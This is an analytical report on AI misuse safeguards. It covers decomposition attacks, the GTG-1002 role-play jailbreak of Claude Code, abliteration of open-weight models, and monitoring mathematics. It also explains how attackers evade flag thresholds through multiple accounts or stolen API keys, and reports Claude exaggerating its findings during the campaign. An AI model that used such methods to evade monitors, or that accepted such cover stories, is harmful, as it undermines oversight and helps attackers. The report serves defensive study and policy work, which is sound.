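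Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both kinds of model improve. Their figures support this better for the weaker model than for the capable one. With Llama 2 70B, replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest, Opus, raised the success rate on flawed programs from 39 to 42.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Replacing Llama 2 70B with the 13-billion-parameter version cut it to 4 per cent. The trend is inconsistent even for the weaker model, since the 7-billion-parameter version did better than the 13-billion one. Mixtral, which was about as good as Mistral 7B at writing flawed programs alone, gained only six points from working with Opus.

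The programming problems were about as hard as those in an advanced university class, and GPT-4 graded the results. Jones and colleagues made little effort to jailbreak the capable models, and they accept that a strong jailbreak might have worked better on some tasks. The experiments are good evidence that combining models helps an attacker who puts in a fixed, modest effort, but weaker evidence about skilled criminals.

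Making a model refuse more requests wouldn't stop attackers from combining it with other models. Even a model that could only explain server logs clearly might help an attacker by preparing the logs for a weaker model that won't refuse to misuse them. A developer's safety tests can also go out of date when its own product hasn't changed, because another company's release gives attackers a new model to combine with it. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their tests for as long as a model is in use.

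### Keeping track of earlier requests

Later research has focused on harder tests and on monitors that take earlier requests into account. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each of which a language model split into three to nine subtasks, six on average. No subtask was supposed to contain both the ability an attacker needs and the details that make its use harmful. To check this, the researchers showed each subtask by itself to three safety classifiers that had not been used to write it, and compared a sample of 150 with human judgements.

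*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on whole sequences of requests. In its harder version, a harmless, unrelated request separates each subtask from the next. A monitor gets credit only if it raises the alarm within a window that closes when the harm takes place. If alarms before the window also earned credit, a monitor could do well by flagging everybody at the first message.

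These tests give the monitor the full sequence, but a real service has to work out which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines what happens when it can't. If a monitor correctly groups all the requests for one project, it can add up the answers and stop the project before it is complete. An attacker can break up the group by using several accounts that the service can't connect. If the service responded by grouping requests from different accounts, it would combine the requests of unrelated honest users and detect attacks that don't exist.

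Suppose an attacker needs six pieces of information, and 20 honest customers a day ask for each one. All six then appear in the service's traffic every day, even without the attacker. If he asks for each piece from a different account, the daily count for each rises from 20 to 21. The service can stop him by refusing one essential piece to everybody, but it would then turn away 20 honest customers a day.

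The service can do better if honest requests come in recognisable groups. The staff of an engineering firm, for example, might have asked related questions from the same accounts for months, while an attacker's accounts are new. According to the same paper, a defence can then treat new groups with suspicion while blocking few honest users. But if many honest users also arrive in new groups that look the same, any increase in protection must block more of them. Identity checks help because they make it harder to open accounts that nobody can link to one another.

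### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes decomposition in a real attack. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

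The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software used Claude to split each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to other instances of Claude. The software also recorded the attack's progress and pooled the results of many sessions. Anthropic says each job looked legitimate in isolation.

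Decomposition can be only part of the explanation. Trying stolen passwords on a company's systems looks legitimate only to someone who believes that the company agreed to the test. The instance of Claude that divided up the work must also have had a fairly broad view of it. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to the operation. GTG-1002 therefore combined decomposition with a jailbreak, and the role-play let Claude do the harmful tasks that Jones and colleagues gave to a weaker model.

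Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing a database and an operator spent five to 20 minutes. People account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these examples, less than the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The company based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't say what its figures are percentages of, so they are best read as rough.

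The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

The cover story worked for long enough to launch the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At the campaign's peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, far more than a person could. This speed made the group conspicuous, and a slower campaign spread over more accounts would have been harder to notice. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the organisations affected.

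Outsiders can check little of this account. Anthropic published no network addresses or file signatures that other companies could look for in their own records, and it doesn't explain why it attributes the campaign to China. It could observe only what happened on Claude, so it may have missed the operators' work elsewhere. Describing the attack as "largely executed without human intervention" also somewhat overstates its autonomy, because people approved each major step.

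The case cannot establish Anthropic's broader warning that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks like this. GTG-1002 mostly used standard, freely available security tools, which supports the warning. But Anthropic also describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group had built its own software to connect Claude to those tools. A less experienced group would have had to build similar software or get it from someone else.

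### When the attacker holds the model

Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access. Once people have copies on their own machines, the developer can't withdraw those copies or add safeguards to them.

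Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but users can remove it. They can retrain the model on examples of compliance, or use abliteration, which finds the pattern in the weights that produces refusals and cancels it. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. Free tools can abliterate a small model in minutes. By late September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, had more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

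The score measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether a person could act on it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and removing its refusals does not add capabilities it lacked. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models.

We therefore learn little about an open model's deployed security by testing how well it refuses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. It makes more sense to assume that users will get around the safeguards and to measure what the model can do without them. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained its own open model,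 gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer attacks. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. This test uses the right threat model, although someone with better training methods might later train the same weights to be more capable.

Some developers offer a limited version of this power by letting customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies examples, and the developer does the training and keeps the weights. A malicious customer might weaken the model's refusals this way, but the developer can inspect the examples, keep running its classifiers on the answers, and close the account, none of which it can do when someone else has the weights.

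Z.ai (Zhipu) had to deal with this difference when it released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. On 14 August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen report that these controls included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai can run the screening and monitoring on its own service, but it can't make people who download the model use them.

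After the release, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several connected stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's finding of no refusals is consistent with theirs.

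### How long safeguards on closed models matter

If criminals can soon download an equally capable model with no working safeguards, protecting a closed model only delays them. AISI tried to measure how long that delay is for computer attacks. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in simulated networks. One exercise has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

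On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the 20-hour exercise, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may not carry over to well-protected companies. It probably overestimated the open models' lag slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

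The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a long exercise cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. It was less capable in these exercises, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

If open models trail closed ones by six months, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep its attack capabilities from most criminals for only about six months. A universal jailbreak found on launch day would eliminate that delay, while one found in the fifth month would shorten it by only a few weeks. Each more capable closed model starts a new delay. Safeguards on closed models therefore matter most for whatever the newest models can do that older ones couldn't, and defenders have to use the delay to find and repair flaws.

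AISI doesn't claim the lag will stay the same. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in attack skill it had seen, and its July results couldn't show how soon open models would match them. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

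Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models depend on what counts as catching up. Z.ai announced it a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say that both models can build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Open models may therefore have gained the same general ability in under five months without yet being as good at it.

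In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered those risks after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". The number of disclosures isn't enough to judge the risks, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws. Lambert thinks the strain on emergency security teams may be a sign that the system is working.

### Giving vetted users fewer restrictions

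Under tiered access, a company gives vetted users a less restricted version of its closed model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing for defensive use, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used this early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it, so the number of repairs would be a better measure of what the early access achieved.

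CyberScoop describes the original tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme as GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with special access for verified defensive work, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Daybreak Blue now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers specialised models for riskier research, such as developing ways to exploit a flaw.

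OpenAI reviews applicants based on their identity, their intended use, the risks, and how much they could contribute to security in general. Individuals must be at least 18. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying that it also relies on account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

GTG-1002 shows why a company would want such checks, since its operators only had to tell Claude that they were security professionals. Verification makes that lie harder to tell, but no account check can establish what someone will do. A government could set up a real security firm, or someone at an honest firm could be dishonest. Stealing an approved account also gives a thief a more useful model than stealing an ordinary one, which is presumably why OpenAI requires extra account security. The legal attestation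 deters people with a reputation or a business to lose, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

Stricter checks exclude more honest people. Suppose 20,000 people apply, 20 of them are attackers, and the review stops 95 per cent of the attackers but also rejects 10 per cent of everyone else. The review then lets in one attacker and turns away about 2,000 honest applicants. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what attackers could have done with an open model instead, and how much the rejected honest applicants would have done for security.

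Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that control should not be left to a few closed-model companies. Z.ai has a commercial interest in saying so, but the people it mentions often maintain software that much larger organisations depend on. Part of OpenAI's answer is to let approved security companies use its restricted models for their clients. OpenAI says access stays with the approved company, so a small organisation that can find and afford a partner can get help without going through the review itself.

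Some defenders don't discover that they need access until an attack has begun. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

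## Monitoring after release: what it catches and what it costs

The safeguards that wrongly classified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack ran while the investigators waited for an answer. Monitoring after release gives a company more time to decide. Its staff can compare a suspicious conversation with the rest of the account's history, look for similar requests from other accounts, and act days later, though by then the user already has the answer.

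Monitoring usually starts with a classifier that takes little compute and flags a small share of all conversations. A slower, more accurate model checks the flagged conversations, and people read those it also flags. They may warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. The company then uses what it learned to build a new safeguard. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious computer activity, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour of the riskiest users.

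Some cases begin with leads from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the places its leads come from. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a group of Cambodian fraudsters after a lead from WhatsApp.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will raise 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is true. In general, the share of true flags is

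πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of conversations that are malicious, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-positive rate. The result is so low because π is only one in 100,000. Halving the false-positive rate would raise the share of true flags from 0.9 to just 1.9 per cent. For half of the flags to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

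A second check on the flagged conversations is a cheaper solution. If it also detects 95 per cent of the malicious conversations it receives and wrongly passes on 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 90 of the 95 true flags remain, along with 100 false ones. At ten minutes each, four people could read these in a working day, whereas the original 10,095 would take about 210 people.

This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on conversations the first one wrongly flagged as it is on any others. It may not be, since both could easily flag a nurse's question about lethal doses. If the second check wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless conversations it received, 1,000 false flags would remain and only 8 per cent of all flags would be true. The two-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic reduces this problem by combining models that tend to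 make different mistakes.

Even in the favourable case, more than half of the remaining flags are false. If a company automatically closed every account still flagged after the second check, it would shut out 100 honest customers a day to stop 90 malicious conversations. The company therefore has to have people read the flagged conversations or find more evidence about each account.

### Counting flags per account

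The cheapest extra evidence is the number of flags an account has already collected. A harmless account with 200 conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent will have an average of 0.2 flags from the first classifier. If the flags are independent, the chance of five or more is

P(5 or more) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(200, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of 200. This comes to about two in a million. An attacker who makes 300 attempts from one account will collect around 285 flags at a detection rate of 95 per cent. If the attacker found a disguise that got nine out of ten attempts past the classifier, the account would still collect about 30.

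Spreading the attempts over several accounts weakens this evidence. An attacker who knows that the service reviews accounts with five flags can abandon each account after four. The service can respond by lowering its threshold, but this burdens honest customers much more than the attacker.

| Flags that trigger a review | Harmless accounts reviewed, per million | Accounts needed to hide 300 flagged attempts |
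|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 150 |
| 2 | 17,500 | 300 |
| 1 | 181,000 | Impossible to hide |

Lowering the threshold from five flags to two makes the attacker open four times as many accounts, but it also increases the number of harmless accounts under review about 8,000-fold. It makes more sense to keep the higher threshold and link accounts that seem to belong to the same person, for example through payment details. If the service links all 75 of the attacker's accounts, the group has 300 flags in total, compared with about 15 for 75 harmless accounts.

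The figure of two in a million also depends on false flags being independent, but in practice they cluster around certain people. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a security researcher or toxicologist whose ordinary work triggers a flag in 5 per cent of conversations. These customers will average ten flags each in 200 conversations, and almost all of them will reach the threshold of five. They would add nearly 1,000 accounts per million to the two that reach it by chance. Counting flags therefore picks out unusual accounts well, but it can't separate dangerous users from honest ones who work on dangerous subjects.

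Companies need to monitor batches of traffic as well as single conversations, because batches contain information that single conversations lack. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, found that an automated attack beat leading classifiers but set off many flags on accounts exempt from bans.

Attackers can hide in a batch by using somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to identify itself. The hacktivist's program switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. A business that sends a million harmless requests a day would already produce about 1,000 false flags, so a few dozen more might look like normal variation. The key's owner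 also has a genuine history and payment details, so identity checks are useless against this method.

### Training a new filter from a few attacks

Once a company has found a new jailbreak, it can try to block the whole method before many people use it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this as an alternative to a filter that nobody can break. They tested it on three language models, including GPT-4o, each with a separate model checking its inputs.

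Peng and colleagues chose six known jailbreaking methods and gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then imitated the example, producing up to 1,000 new jailbreaks in the same style but for different harmful requests. They call this "proliferation". They trained the input filter on these imitations, along with ordinary conversations so that it wouldn't learn to block everything.

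With one example per method, the new filter cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240. Against variants it had not trained on, such as the same trick with a different code, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Much of the gain came from the imitations. When the team trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set of imitations. The new filter refused harmless requests slightly more often than before.

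In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns for the service to block. This also worked well on the original methods but considerably worse on the variants, presumably because the patterns matched the wording of the attacks more than the idea behind them.

These results are impressive for so little data, but the researchers chose the variants in advance. Nobody studied the new filter and designed an attack to get around it. Attacks designed that way broke most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a company responds might exploit weaknesses in the process.

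Other research has tried to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that an ordinary filter's success rate in blocking jailbreaks fell to as low as 12 per cent for attacks absent from its training data. The paper's own filter flagged 96 per cent of such attacks as unfamiliar and learned to block all of them after a median of two updates. These tests used published jailbreaks, so they show how well the filter learns known methods that were left out of its training.

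Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that has been running on real traffic since April 2026. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a small filter that its customers place in front of their language models. To find harmful subjects that the filter has never learned about, the system gives each conversation x a novelty score,

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))),

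where φ(x) is a list of numbers that represents the conversation's meaning, and the sum runs over the ten most similar conversations x′ in the training data. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely resembles its neighbours scores near zero.

The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99 per cent of the training data. About 1 per cent of familiar traffic should also score that high, which would be far too much for people to read, so the system groups similar conversations and sends a group to Sangfor's staff only when it has at least 30 members. A method used by one careful attacker would probably never form a group that large. Ming and colleagues don't rely on the score to find new jailbreaks. Staff collect those from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

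When staff confirm a problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. For a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the filter learns to recognise harmful requests rather than the topic. Other programs check the examples, retrain the filter and test it.

Ming and colleagues report that a new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. These figures come from Sangfor, which employs several of the researchers. The process starts only after staff have confirmed the problem, so the 16 to 24 hours presumably exclude the time needed to notice it.

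How much a fast update helps depends on how much harm one successful jailbreak can do. If 50 people a day use a new jailbreak to write fraudulent letters, a fix after 24 hours lets through 50 uses, while one after 90 hours lets through almost 190. The faster fix is worthwhile in that case, but if one of the first 50 people gets usable instructions for a weapon, even that fix comes too late. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can do great harm.

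Attackers have automated the same kind of response. Anthropic's threat report describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. A defence that takes a day to retrain may therefore face an attacker who can adapt in less time.

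### What the companies' threat reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on people they have banned. OpenAI began doing so in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These reports are among the few public sources on how criminals and governments use chatbots, and much of what they describe is routine office work.

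OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The fraudsters used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports that listed how much they aimed to take from each victim. They probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's main evidence for this scale was what the fraudsters typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims.

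The same report shows that a refusal may achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Other parts of the operation used Chinese models on the operators' own computers, out of OpenAI's reach.

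Successful misuse of a chatbot doesn't guarantee a successful operation either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that used VPNs to hide their location, probably in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its service. They produced comments and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found attracted little or no visible response. The safeguards failed to keep these users out, but the users apparently gained little capability from the chatbot.

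Anthropic's September 2026 report covers more serious cases. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company found many kinds of attackers using AI agents as GTG-1002 had, including individuals without government backing. The French-speaking hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against at least four sites, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for political campaigns. This case is better evidence than GTG-1002 that small operations can now carry out such attacks. It isn't evidence that beginners can, because the hacktivist had also built custom software to find and test stolen keys.

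All these reports, like Google's account of attempts to clone Gemini, cover only the people the companies caught. If a company bans twice as many accounts as the year before, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have got better at detecting it. Anthropic says the 832 accounts in its study were "just a subset" of those it banned, chosen because it had enough detail to analyse them. It also says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel.

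The people companies catch are also likely to be more careless than those they miss. Some of the Cambodian fraudsters asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Chinese operators uploaded their own work reports. A more disciplined group might have used ChatGPT only for translation and revealed almost nothing about its purpose.

For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Anthropic's statement that it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful computer tasks, and that may well partly explain the finding. But attackers had less time to use the newer models, and the company could have missed some cases.

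Companies could roughly estimate how many operations they miss by comparing their own findings with outside reports. Suppose monitoring finds 100 operations in a year, partners separately report 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 40 per cent of the partners' cases, so if it found the same share of all operations, there were about 250 in total. The estimate would be too low if the same skilled attackers avoided both kinds of detection, but it would still be more informative than the number of bans.

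### Delay, privacy and missing records

Detection often takes longer than the attack. Anthropic reports that criminals connected to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They used an AI key stolen from another victim for about three weeks. Closing an account after three weeks can prevent further attacks, but it doesn't help a company that lost its data on the first day.

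The effect of a delay is easy to calculate for an attacker who keeps trying to jailbreak a model. Suppose each attempt has a chance d of raising a flag and a chance p of succeeding without one. If the service closes the account at the kth flag, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then is

1 − (d / (d + p))ᵏ.

With d at 95 per cent, p at 1 per cent and k at five, the attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. This assumes the service acts as soon as the fifth flag appears. If a person has to review the account first and the attacker's program makes 100 more attempts in the meantime, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. Blocking flagged accounts until they are reviewed would prevent those attempts, but it would lock out all the honest customers whose accounts are waiting.

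Human review also reduces users' privacy. In the example of 10 million conversations a day, reviewers would read 100 harmless conversations daily even after the second check, or 36,500 a year. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and a cautious classifier often flags those subjects. If reviewers looked through 200 conversations in each wrongly flagged account, they would see 20,000 conversations a day. Anthropic's automatic summaries reduce how much of the original text people need to read, but the company still has to process and keep information about every user.

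Zero data retention spares some business customers this loss of privacy, but it leaves reviewers with nothing to read. The provider could keep only a count of each account's flags. That would reveal an account with 285 flags, but an account with ten might belong to an attacker or a toxicologist, and the provider couldn't check which. A customer that keeps its own records can investigate, unless the customer is the attacker.

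Keeping records for a limited time, such as the 30 days that apply to Claude Fable 5, is a compromise. It lets reviewers examine recent conversations but not older ones. If someone spread a project over three months, the records of the first parts could be gone by the time the later parts raised suspicion.

### Reporting jailbreaks and sharing them

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks that monitoring misses, but they often struggle to report them. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report them. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report by rules that the researcher can't see.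 Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent.

The agreements have a sensible purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it could help a criminal. But they last indefinitely, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. Companies also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them an incentive to grade reports as less serious than they are.

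Anthropic treats jailbreaks for computer attacks differently. Its programme for Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone and doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can inform other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure from the US government rather than any difference in risk.

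Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products, but these provide no way to describe a method that works across many requests. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper says he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

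Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields, so an ordinary reporting programme isn't suitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support this reply for filters, and a filter update is enough to justify accepting a report. Google's argument is stronger if it means making the model itself resistant, which a new filter doesn't do.

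Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and produced the leaderboard of jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Readers can easily check their description of the programmes' terms, but their account of the companies' motives is partly speculation.

They propose that companies publish their grading rules, accept reports all year, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify all affected companies at once, and publish how long each took to respond. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in cybersecurity since 1988, receiving reports of software flaws and coordinating repairs between companies.

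The comparison with software is useful but imperfect. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, and it is then safe to publish the details. Retraining a filter may block the reported jailbreak and similar ones but miss a more distant variant, which the published method could help somebody find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential even after a fix.

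Companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they can share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as the identity of attackers, and worrying new capabilities. This could help with attackers who move between services, since each company would otherwise have to discover them separately.

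The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, and that this has improved their safeguards. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared or how quickly anyone acted on them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, had already called the details of implementation and use "unclear". The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that are not members. Until it does, an attacker its members have identified can move to another company that has received no warning.

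In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and says the mechanisms for all three are at an early stage. Reporting usually means that a company informs an authority after something has gone wrong, while response means containing the damage. A report to a regulator weeks after an attack may help investigators establish who was responsible, but another company needs the jailbreak itself soon after the attack to train a filter against it.

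Outside researchers have begun to build part of the clearinghouse. In July 2026, a group from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a concrete first step, although it still depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

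## How serious a bypass is: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the scales that followed

A company or government that learns of a reported jailbreak has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about the same report, and Anthropic withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. AI companies have since proposed two scales for rating jailbreaks.

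### How Anthropic protected Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive work. Fable 5 had the same skills but went to the public, so its safeguards had to keep people from using them.

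Much of this work fell to classifiers that check requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic divides requests about computer security into four categories. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission.)

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
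| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from some false positives |

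The blocked requests in the last two rows make up what Anthropic calls the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, and Anthropic blocks them to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, blocking a harmless request costs b, and answering a harmful one costs h. Blocking is better when ph is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

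p > b / (b + h).

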